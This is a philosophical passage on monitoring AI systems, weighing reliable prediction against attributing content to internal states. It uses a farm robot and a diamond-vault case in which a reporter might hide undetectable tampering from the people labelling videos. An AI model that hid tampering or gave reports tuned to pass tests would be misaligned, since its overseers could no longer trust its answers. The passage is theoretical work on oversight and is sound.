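If a farmer had a perfect simulator of everything a farm robot would do in any situation, the farmer could see in simulation whether the sheep survived and reject a robot that let in dangerous animals. This would require the concept of a living sheep, but not a theory of what the robot's internal states were about. So in principle, monitoring a system requires only reliable prediction.

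Nobody can simulate every situation, but attributing content helps us predict how a system will behave in new ones. The claim that U responds to snow summarises thousands of possible tests and helps us choose which to try next. Egan's view that content is a gloss fits this use well, since the attribution is useful as long as the predictions hold. We can judge alarms, the Jacobian lens and most entries in a thought log by the same standard.

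The vault is a harder case because the developers cannot check the predictions that matter most, which are about tampering that nobody can detect. They could create some test cases by hiding the evidence of tampering from the people who label the videos while recording the truth in another way. Passing these tests would be evidence for a direct translator, but a more capable thief might find a method that the tests did not cover. An account of how the reporter uses the predictor's states would then give the developers a reason to trust its answers beyond the tests. The account would have to distinguish the diamond from its image, but not from its undetached parts.

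The robot's programmers could use the simulator to predict what follows from preferring a tame wolf or a feral dog, but the choice depends on what the farmer wants, however good the predictions are. If the farmer cares only about the sheep, the right choice is whichever animal is better for them. If the farmer also cares about dogs and has never thought about tame wolves, there may be no fact about which map fits the original goal. A better theory of content could not supply one, so the robot should ask the farmer before it opens the gate.
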